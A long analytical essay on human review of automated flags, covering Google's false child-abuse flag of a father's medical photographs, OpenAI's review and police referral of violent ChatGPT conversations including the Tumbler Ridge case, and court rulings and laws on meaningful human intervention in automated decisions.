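Macnish had examined the reviewer's role more closely in *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), a paper on security cameras. He compares cameras that people watch without help, cameras that a computer monitors alone, and a mixture in which the computer alerts an operator. He prefers the mixture, partly because unaided operators can't watch everything. In Glasgow in 2007, eight operators were responsible for 420 monitors.

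Operators in this position have to choose whom to watch, and they may choose badly. In a British study from the 1990s, teenagers were less than 15 percent of the population but 39 percent of the people operators singled out and 65 percent of those they watched for no obvious reason. Macnish warns that the study is old and covered only 25 operators at three sites.

Macnish then distinguishes two ways of combining computer and human monitoring. A "blinkered" operator sees only the scenes that the computer flags, while an "unblinkered" operator receives alerts but can still look at anything. He imagines Jessica visiting a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys while her former boyfriend, John, is operating the street cameras. John can follow her on camera if he is unblinkered, but if he is blinkered he will see her only when the computer flags something suspicious.

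Blinkered review is therefore better for privacy, and Macnish thinks it will generally be preferable once computers are good enough at recognising threats. But the operator has less chance to use sympathy or common sense, and may start approving whatever the computer suggests. Macnish proposes that letting some extra false flags through could help, because operators who know that 60 percent of alerts are wrong may be less inclined to trust them.

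The harm done by a false flag depends on what the reviewer has to look at. Using extra false flags to keep operators alert is reasonable for a street camera. If the computer flags a man bending down beside a car, and the operator sees that he is tying his shoe, the man has lost almost no privacy, since any passer-by could have seen the same thing. But it would be hard to justify keeping moderators alert with extra false flags that showed them other people's children undressed.

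### A father's medical photographs

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a false flag of this kind. In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom the newspaper calls Mark, noticed that his son's penis was swollen and took photographs to track the problem. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment, so Mark's wife sent some from his phone to hers and uploaded them for the doctor. The doctor used them to help diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics, which cleared it up.

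Mark's phone automatically copied his photographs to Google's servers, where the company's software scanned them. Companies use two kinds of scanning software. One kind, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, recognises copies of abuse images that are already in a database. The other, which Google developed in 2018, looks for abuse in images that nobody has reported before, and it flagged Mark's photographs. This kind can lead police to children who are still in danger, but it also has to distinguish abuse from a family's own pictures.

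| Who or what examined Mark's files | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's software | Photographs copied from his phone | Flagged |
| Google reviewer | The flagged photographs | Upheld |
| Google, in a wider search | The rest of his account | A second file judged problematic |
| San Francisco police | Everything Google held about him | No crime |
| Google, on appeal | His explanation, and later the police report | Account not restored |

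Google disabled the account two days after Mark took the photographs. He soon realised that Google had probably taken them for child pornography. He had once worked on an automated system for removing videos and knew that such systems often include a human reviewer, so he assumed that this person would clear up the mistake. But human moderators had already seen the photographs and judged that they broke Google's rules, according to a later New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*.

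After a reviewer upholds a flag like this, Google searches the account for other abuse material. In Mark's case, it found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video and could no longer watch it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that calls the original flag mistaken, says Google employees looked through his entire collection of photos of family and friends. The New York Times reports only that a review of the account turned up the video, so it is less clear how much of the collection people saw.

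Google also reported Mark to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), as American law requires when a company finds such material. NCMEC, which runs the national clearing house for these reports, received 29.3 million of them in 2021. That was about 80,000 a day, or an average of 2,000 for each of its 40 analysts.

The analysts did not need to examine every report closely, because most contained images that other people had reported before. They concentrated on new images, which might show a child whom nobody had yet protected. This is a sensible priority, but it made Mark's case urgent because the images were new, as any harmless picture a parent takes would be. NCMEC later counted his son among more than 4,260 potential new victims.

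Within a week of the photographs, a police investigator had obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history, messages, documents, photographs and videos. Mark found out ten months later, when the police sent him copies by post. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to tell Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address had stopped working when Google disabled his account, which also provided his phone service.

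The investigator said he could not help Mark with Google, which rejected a second appeal that included the police report. A lawsuit would have cost about $7,000, and Mark decided it was probably not worth it. A father in Houston, Cassio, had almost the same experience that week with pictures he took for a paediatrician. He showed a detective his messages with the doctor and was quickly cleared, but he lost his account too. According to Pixel Envy, neither man ever got his account back, though one recovered some of the data Google had given to the police.

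### Why Google and the police disagreed

Google could fairly answer that its rules may be stricter than criminal law. The journalist who investigated the case saw Mark's photographs and found the decision to flag them understandable, because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Google had also consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers could recognise medical conditions.

The reviewers said they saw no rash or redness in the photographs. But the boy's symptom was swelling, and a doctor who knew why the parents had taken the photographs had used them to diagnose him. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told the newspaper that it is hard to account for things a photograph does not show, such as the photographer's intentions. A more careful look at Mark's photographs might not have helped, since they did not show why they were taken.

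The wider search was also poorly suited to clearing him. Google was looking for more abuse material, not for an innocent explanation, and the account might not have contained one because his wife had sent the pictures to the doctor from her own phone. Searching more of someone's private life gives an organisation more chances to find something that looks bad, as the video did, but it helps an innocent person only if the explanation is there and the reviewer is looking for it.

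Carissa Byrne Hessick, another law professor, suggested that it was easier for Google to refuse such customers than to decide what parents may photograph. This fits the earlier calculation about reviewers' incentives, because Google would face outrage if it restored an abuser's account but would lose very little if it lost one innocent customer.

Nobody knows how many other parents have been through this. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If one in 1,000 of those decisions was wrong, about 270 people wrongly lost their accounts. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* states that the company has an "incredibly low false positive rate", but attributes this to comparing files with confirmed abuse images, which is not how Google found Mark's photographs. Google also stands by its decisions about Mark and Cassio, so it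 would presumably count both as correct flags in its own figures.

A mistake can also spread, because NCMEC adds new abuse images to the database that technology companies use for scanning. If its staff misjudged an innocent photograph, that photograph could set off flags elsewhere. When Mark's wife learned about the database, she deleted the pictures from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her as well. Google trained its own software partly on potentially illegal material it found in users' accounts, which could pass on reviewers' errors, as false fraud findings can.

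Google later changed its appeals process. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes the case of a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. She waited four months to get her account back, and Google restored it only after The New York Times asked about the case.

Under the rules on its help pages, Google considers up to two appeals and restores the account if one succeeds. A second appeal can include more information, which might have helped a parent with a doctor's letter. But anyone who appeals must agree to let Google review the account's data, so even a wrongly flagged person has to accept another search.

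### When a reviewer's look replaces a warrant

In the United States, human review can also remove a legal protection. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's private papers, but it restricts the government and not private companies. If a company has already opened a file and hands it over, police can usually open it without a warrant, provided they look no further than the company did. Courts reason that the company's search has already destroyed the owner's privacy in that file. Police may therefore not need a warrant to view a flagged photograph that a Google employee has already viewed.

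Courts have disagreed about whether investigators need a warrant to open files that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had opened the attachments before Google reported them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled the search unlawful because the investigator learned more from opening the attachments than Google had learned from the match.

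The appeals court that covers New York took the same view of a similar match in *United States v. Maher* (2024), although it let prosecutors use the evidence because police had acted in good faith. Two other appeals courts had earlier allowed police to open matched files without a warrant, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020). Both courts considered such matches so reliable that looking at the file did little more than confirm what the company had reported.

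The *Wilson* and *Maher* rulings are consistent with Posner's view to the extent that they treat a human look as more revealing than a scan. As a result, a user whose file has been examined only by a computer keeps the protection of a warrant, but may lose it if a careful company has a person check the file.

Skipping a judge's review probably makes only a modest practical difference for matches to known images, because such a match is strong evidence and a judge would usually grant the warrant. Wrong flags seem more likely with new images, where a judge's independent view would be more useful. But company staff are also most likely to have viewed new images before the police receive them, so the review may be missing in the cases where an innocent person needs it most.

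Police still need a warrant to see the rest of the account, but that requirement did not prevent the search in Mark's case. A judge who sees only a report about explicit pictures of a child has no more access to the medical explanation than Google's reviewer had.

### Whether review spares people a report

If companies sent every flag straight to the police, police would investigate many more innocent people. Suppose software wrongly flags 1,000 family photographs and moderators clear 900 of them. Without the moderators, police would receive 1,000 false reports instead of 100. A parent would surely rather have a stranger at Google glance at one picture than have a detective read years of messages, and parents whose photographs are cleared may never know that anyone looked.

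This is a good argument for having moderators look at the flagged file. It does not justify the wider search of the account, which happens only after a moderator upholds the flag and so does not help the parents whom moderators clear. The other 100 parents undergo the extra intrusion of a moderator looking at the file, and then everything that the review was supposed to prevent.

The argument also leaves out the child. In Mark's case, his son suffered the most intimate exposure, because strangers examined the boy's body to decide whether someone had abused him. If he had been a victim, most people would think this clearly justified. He was not, so a better filter would have protected him more than a better reviewer. Google also trains its software on innocent images to try to keep it from flagging babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers.

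Some false flags will remain, and the simplest way to resolve one like Mark's is to ask the parent. A company has reason not to ask before it reports a suspected abuser, who might destroy evidence or threaten the child. But Google told Mark within two days that it had disabled his account for harmful content, and the notice linked to a list of reasons that included child sexual abuse, so asking him after that would have revealed little more to him. Mark explained the infection in his first appeal. With the parent's permission, a company could check such an explanation with the doctor and, if the doctor confirmed it, restore the account and tell the police.

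## Chatbot conversations passed to company staff and to police

The photographs that Google flagged showed something that had already happened. When an AI company flags a conversation about violence, the reviewer usually has to judge from text what the user will do next. People who write about killing may be writing a crime novel, trying to understand an attack in the news, or venting about a boss they will never hurt. Some are frightened by their own thoughts and want help.

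### From a flagged message to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what the company does when someone seems to be using ChatGPT to plan violence. Automated systems check what users write and how they behave for warning signs. These systems include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats, and language models that reason about the text. When they flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time.

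The staff can dismiss the flag, give the case a low priority, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation. A low priority neither upholds the flag nor clears the user. In an investigation, staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

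Reviewers therefore apply two tests. A user who breaks the company's rules on violence can be banned, but is reported to the police only if they seem dangerous in the near future. Many banned users should never come to police attention.

Reading the wider conversation can help an innocent user, because the context may well explain the flagged message. OpenAI's staff look at that context before they decide, whereas Google searched the rest of Mark's account only after upholding the flag. A novelist's earlier chats, for instance, will probably include chapters and character names. But this also means that a stranger reads the novelist's drafts, and perhaps much more.

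Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI does not describe any way to contest a referral to the police. An innocent person may first learn of the flag when officers arrive. A way to contest referrals would be hard to design, because warning someone beforehand could help a real attacker.

Parents may hear about a flag too. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In October the company announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause the account if this kept happening. When a chat ends automatically, no person checks whether the flag was wrong, but losing a chat is a mild penalty and nobody has to read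 the conversation to impose it.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. The company banned the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and then herself.

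The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI employees considered alerting Canadian police months before the attack. According to Osman (2026), in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, they decided that the messages did not meet the test for a referral. OpenAI says the account did not meet its standard at the time, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by the law professor Geist (2026) in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

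British Columbia gives a different account in a lawsuit it filed in September 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. The complaint draws on the Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers, and alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police but the company's leaders did not act on the recommendation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). More than 30 survivors and victims' families have brought their own cases. The province says that Altman apologised and expressed deep regret that OpenAI had not contacted the police.

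If the province is right, the people who knew the case best recognised the danger but were overruled, so more careful reviewers would not have changed the outcome. The failure would lie with whoever overruled them. If the staff concluded that the account did not meet the standard, either the standard was too strict or they misapplied it.

The ban achieved little. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account. A ban removes a user from the company's service, but someone planning an attack is just as dangerous without it and may be harder to notice. The best argument for a referral is that the police could have compared the messages with whatever else they knew about the teenager.

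It is still difficult to say whether OpenAI's decision was unreasonable at the time, because the company has not published how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have reported them along with this one, but if there were 5,000, reporting them all would have sent police to thousands of harmless people.

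### Looser criteria and older chats

Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had made its criteria more flexible. A user could pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new rules, the company would refer to police the account it had banned in June 2025.

The change is sensible, since few attackers are likely to type out a complete plan. But the letter's example does not show whether the new criteria can identify the next attacker without also flagging many people who resemble one. That is harder than writing a rule that would have caught a case everyone now knows about.

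OpenAI did not say when it had changed them, although Global News asked several times. The date matters because, if the change came before the attack, the company could have gone back to its banned accounts, applied the new test and found this one in time.

Solomon asked OpenAI for that kind of search: he wanted it to reassess the conversations it had flagged over the previous year and send any that met the new standard to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. Altman told him that reassessments were already under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, for its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

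A search like this means that a reviewer's decision to clear a wrongly flagged user is not final. Staff could clear someone in 2025 and report them in 2026 for the same words, if OpenAI still has the conversations. A message from ten months ago is also weak evidence of what its writer will do this week. To judge whether a risk is imminent, the reviewer would have to read what the person has written since, and might have to do so again each time the criteria change.

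### Why companies are likely to report more people

Most of the pressure on OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge was to refer more users to police. Canadian ministers threatened to legislate if the company did not change its protocols quickly, The Logic reported. OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. The lawsuits seek damages for a referral the company did not make, and British Columbia also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI handles such conversations.

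After an attack that a company failed to report to police, everyone can ask who knew, but a needless police visit usually stays private. The person visited may not know that an AI company was involved, and has good reason not to tell the neighbours.

The earlier calculation about reviewers' incentives also applies to companies. If a company considers a missed attack 1,000 times as bad for itself as a needless referral, it will do best by reporting anyone with more than about a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking. About 999 of every 1,000 people reported at that threshold would never have hurt anybody.

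Many people would accept that trade. Eight deaths are far worse than a short conversation with a police officer, and a society that cared equally about everyone involved might also choose a low threshold. The argument is weaker when the encounter is more than a short conversation. Officers who expect a mass murderer may arrive armed and frightened, as they did at the school in Baltimore County, and a suspect may spend weeks in custody.

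Referring conversations to the police can also reduce safety. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may tell a chatbot what they would not tell a doctor, and the chatbot can urge them to get help. If people believe that such conversations will bring the police, some will stop having them. Nobody knows how many attacks these conversations prevent, if any, so it is hard to compare that number with the number of attacks that referrals might stop.

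Companies have some reasons to limit referrals. Investigations take staff time, and customers who expect to be reported may leave. But those losses are gradual and hard to trace to any one referral.

### When one user in a million is dangerous

Very few users are planning an attack, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly people who are not. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. The filter flags 80 of those 100 and 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers then decide whom to refer to police, using either a narrow test or a looser one.

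| | Narrow test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Other users referred | 500 of 100,000 | 2,000 of 100,000 |
| Share of referrals that are wrong | 89% | 97% |

Under the narrow test, reviewers clear 99.5 percent of the false flags, far more than reviewers did in the studies of face matching or child protection, but nearly nine out of ten referrals are still wrong. For half of the referrals to be right, reviewers would have to refer no more than one in about 1,700 false flags while still catching 60 dangerous users.

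In this invented example, the looser test finds 12 more dangerous people and reports 1,500 more harmless ones, or 125 for each additional dangerous person. Readers will disagree about whether that is worth it. A company that knew its own numbers could at least state how many more harmless people it was reporting to find each additional dangerous one.

Real reviewers would probably do worse than in either column, because a harmless message that sets off the filter is likely to worry a human reader too.

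### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so this was roughly one referral per 4.5 million users. With so few referrals, OpenAI is evidently not sending every alarming chat to the police.

The small number does not show that the referrals were accurate, since most of them could still have been false flags.

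Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or agency and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, it isn't clear whether the looser criteria have led to more reports. The company also did not say how many cases ended in an arrest or a charge, or how many came to nothing. It did not publish the number of conversations its systems flagged or its staff dismissed, so outsiders can't calculate how often reviewers clear people or how many users have had a stranger read their chats.

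OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and is to cover the second half of 2026. The reports are to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to any particular figures. In February it promised the Canadian government that it would work on transparency about its reporting to police. Geist wants more of this transparency instead of more police reporting. The missing figures are a good argument for this position, because a government that demands more referrals without knowing what happened to the existing ones can't tell whether it is making anyone safer.

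If police visit a user and no attack follows, even complete figures would not show whether the visit prevented an attack or the user never intended one. A benefit agency, by contrast, can establish later whether a claimant was entitled to the money.

### The arrest of a Brazilian farmer

OpenAI supported its claim that referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" with links to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Diniz (2026) calls him João in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, an article for BBC News Brasil.

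Over about two months, João exchanged messages with ChatGPT that, according to the police, showed a possible plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. A cybercrime unit in the justice ministry passed the information to the state police, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June 2026. The police treated the case as urgent because early information suggested that he meant to kill the boy by 20 June.

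InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's reporting, includes two alarming messages from João. In one, he claimed to have offered someone money to kill both him and his son. In the other, he wrote that he wanted to understand where his desire to kill people came from. Police can investigate the specific claim in the first message, but the second could have come from a man who was about to act or from one who wanted help.

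Police searched João's home and found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose, which they thought might point to suicide. The head of the state's cybercrime police said that officers had confirmed everything the platform told them. That claim seems too strong, because neither the bottles nor the noose shows directly that João intended to kill his son. The noose is evidence that he was in danger himself, and the bottles prove little until a laboratory has tested them.

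João denies that he meant the boy any harm, and his lawyer says he was just talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him in August. Prosecutors had not charged him by then, but he had to wear an electronic tag and could not contact his son or the boy's mother. The investigation was still open in September.

The referral may have saved a child's life. The threat was so specific, and the date only days away, that it would have been hard for OpenAI not to report it or for the police to wait. But OpenAI cited the case as a success while investigators were still trying to establish what João had intended.

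His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what João had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police received less than OpenAI's reviewers had, just as a detective may receive a name from a face search without the other candidates. The replies could show that João and ChatGPT were acting out a story or that the chatbot's questions had encouraged him to go further, but they could also show that it had urged him to seek help and he had returned to his plans. Experts Diniz interviewed stress the need to analyse the whole conversation. OpenAI's own procedure depends on reading messages in context, so it would make sense to send the police that context too.

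### A team that cannot keep up

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described the people who review threats to others as "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One worker, Sarah, used to feel she was reading people's diaries for a living.

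In the worked example, the filter flagged 100,000 conversations. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each and reads for seven hours a day, ten reviewers can get through 420 a day. They would need about 240 working days, nearly a year, to clear the queue, and an imminent threat would be long past by then.

A company in this position can hire more people, let software rank the queue, make the filter stricter or have staff read faster. Ranking gets the worst cases read first, but it also gives the software more influence over who gets reviewed. Faster reading is probably the most dangerous choice for innocent users, because a reviewer can see in a few seconds that a message describes a murder but needs much longer to work out that it is part of a novel.

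A backlog harms most wrongly flagged people less here than it would at a benefit agency, because nothing happens to them while they wait. It may even protect their privacy, because reviewers never get to some of the conversations. Most of the harm falls on the potential victims of a real attacker.

Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting outside experts in Canada assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. These experts would not have to worry about OpenAI's legal bills or customers, and they might know more about local circumstances, but they would probably still fear being blamed for a missed attack. A second organisation would also read the private conversations of every user whose case reached the experts, including users they cleared.

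### Contractors who read ordinary chats

AI companies also have people read conversations that no safety system has flagged. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's answers. This is meant to improve the models, for example by making them flatter users less. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review for this purpose.

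These contractors assess the chatbot's behaviour and do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they review a conversation, though it admits that sensitive details can get through. Threat reviewers, by contrast, assess the user's behaviour, and they need to know which account is involved because they may have to ban it or report its owner.

When a contractor reads someone's chat, it may matter to that person even though they are not under suspicion. Posner thought the intrusion begins when a human reads a private message. If so, a company could invade the privacy of more innocent people by reading chats to improve its chatbot than by reading them to look for killers. Most users probably don't know that contractors read their chats, as one person who works with the prompts told Cox.

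The two practices would begin to merge if contractors passed alarming chats to the safety team. The company could then catch some threats that the filter had missed, but it could also ban or report people whom no software had flagged. To do so, it would first have to undo the anonymity that was supposed to make the contractors' reading acceptable.

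## What the law counts as human review, and what lets it protect someone

An AI company could employ people to read conversations and still let software decide whose account to close. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

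An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if EU or national law allows it. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something national law can allow, so governments have some room to automate checks on benefit claimants. Under any of these exceptions, the person must at least be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Human intervention comes late for someone who has done nothing wrong, and Green points out that many people don't know they can ask for it.

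The word "solely" creates the larger gap. On a literal reading, any human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so an organisation that wants to avoid the rule has a reason to add someone who approves whatever the software produces. Twenty of the 41 policies in Green's survey restricted "solely" automated decisions. Only seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", and none of those defined the word precisely. They suggested that reviewers should be able to overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

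The GDPR also entitles people to extra information about the logic behind a decision that falls under Article 22. Adding a reviewer, even a good one, can take the decision outside the article. The company may then owe the person less of an explanation, although an innocent person needs both the review and the explanation.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

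If the CJEU had accepted this argument, the woman might not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

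The ruling could matter for many flags, since other organisations also act on scores that software produces. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems often do similar preparatory work, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But the ruling depends on the factual finding about refusals, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, and the court did not say what percentage would be enough. That matters in cases like the Dutch student grant checks, where caseworkers at DUO picked only about 6 percent of high-risk students for investigation in 2014. DUO could have argued that the score decided very little, although most of the students it investigated had high scores.

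Frequent agreement between staff and software can be a sign that staff are leaving the decision to the software. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Whether that rate is too high depends on how often the software is right. In the earlier worked example, only 29 percent of flags were correct. Reviewers who upheld 95 percent of all flags would uphold 2,641, of which at least 1,841 would be false. If 95 percent of the flags had been correct, excellent reviewers could also have upheld 95 percent.

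### Why two reviewers were not enough at Uber

Uber used software to look for signs of fraud by its drivers. It told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialised team investigated these signs, and that two members had to agree before the company closed an account. The court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

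In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud and taken away their income from the app without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*.

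The ruling gave three of the four drivers a right to an explanation, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court also refused to let Uber withhold information the drivers needed as trade secrets, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had to reveal the factors behind the decisions and roughly how much each one counted. It did not do so, and a court later imposed a penalty, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the drivers' union.

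Requiring two reviewers to agree protects more people when the reviewers judge independently. In the worked example, a single reviewer upheld 20 percent of the false flags, or 396 wrong outcomes. If a second reviewer of the same quality judged each case independently and both had to agree, they would uphold only 4 percent, or 79. They would also uphold fewer correct flags, 648 instead of 720. But if the second reviewer saw the first one's conclusion and went along with it 80 percent of the time, 317 innocent people would still face a wrong outcome. The EDPS describes both arrangements and notes that reviewers who do not know each other's decisions are more likely to think independently.

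### Airline passengers and the duty to check every match

Airlines send the booking details of every passenger who flies into or out of the EU to a special unit in the country concerned. Computers there compare the details with databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU (2022) decided whether this system was compatible with fundamental rights.

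When staff individually checked the people the computers had flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six turned out to be wrong matches. The court still allowed the system to continue, because it had helped to find some dangerous passengers. But the court held that the system's suitability essentially depended on staff checking the matches properly.

The judgment is much more detailed than Article 22 about what proper checking involves. A person must review every match by non-automated means, using clear and objective criteria, and the unit must keep records of these reviews. The unit may pass a match to other authorities only if the reviewer finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, those authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without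 human review, because it might be impossible to work out why such a system had flagged someone.

Very few passengers are terrorists or serious criminals, so even a tool that is right one time in six could be far better than chance. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) therefore goes a little too far when it objects, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, that the error rate should have been enough to show that the automated analysis was unsuitable.

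But the figure of five in six doesn't show that the reviews were reliable, because it counts only the wrong matches that reviewers caught. Suppose staff checked 600 matches and correctly cleared 500. If they upheld 5 percent of the wrong matches, there would have been about 526 wrong matches in total, and about 26 of the 100 people they passed on would be innocent.

The CJEU also recognised that a false match leads to a careful analysis of the passenger's data. It treated even the transfer of the data to the unit as an interference with privacy, whatever happened to the data afterwards. This position is closer to Solove's view of surveillance than to Posner's.

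### A secret review in the Netherlands

People also examined the cases flagged by SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system that officials aimed at low-income neighbourhoods. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes two stages. A foundation combined data from several public bodies, using code numbers instead of names, and used a risk model to look for suspicious cases. It then sent the identified cases to the social affairs ministry, which examined them further.

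The government kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of examination secret, even from the court judging the system. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the ministry's examination was thorough. Nobody had a duty to tell people that the system had produced a report about them, so an innocent person might never learn that there was anything to correct.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, but it found that submitting one significantly affected the person, even without any legal effect. This supports the view that a flag can burden someone before anyone stops a payment or visits their home.

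The ruling had limited consequences elsewhere. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the court ruled on the circumstances of this one system and said little about automated fraud detection in general. DUO kept using its own risk profile for another three years.

### Newer laws in the EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the system's output. When software identifies someone's face at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. The rules for most high-risk systems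 were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead permits most solely automated decisions, provided that organisations tell people about them and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. This makes it harder for organisations to avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer, although the rules are now weaker.

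### Whether required review makes bad systems acceptable

Green's strongest criticism is that these laws can make faulty software seem safe to use. If reviewers often miss the software's mistakes, requiring a reviewer reassures the public without fixing the problem.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court let sentencing judges consult a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that a score is useless if it must not change any sentence. If it is supposed to change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

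Required review can also shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent black man because of a false face match, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. The investigators should indeed have checked more, but the chief admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time, and he and his colleagues had chosen to use it. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

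Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify both the software and the human oversight of it before using the software. The agency would have to publish a report showing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough, and that people can really oversee it. The proposal would forbid some uses, such as police facial recognition, however well they worked. The evidence on oversight would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job, and the agency would continue to monitor the staff afterwards. Green would have everyone assume that review does not work until an agency has this evidence.

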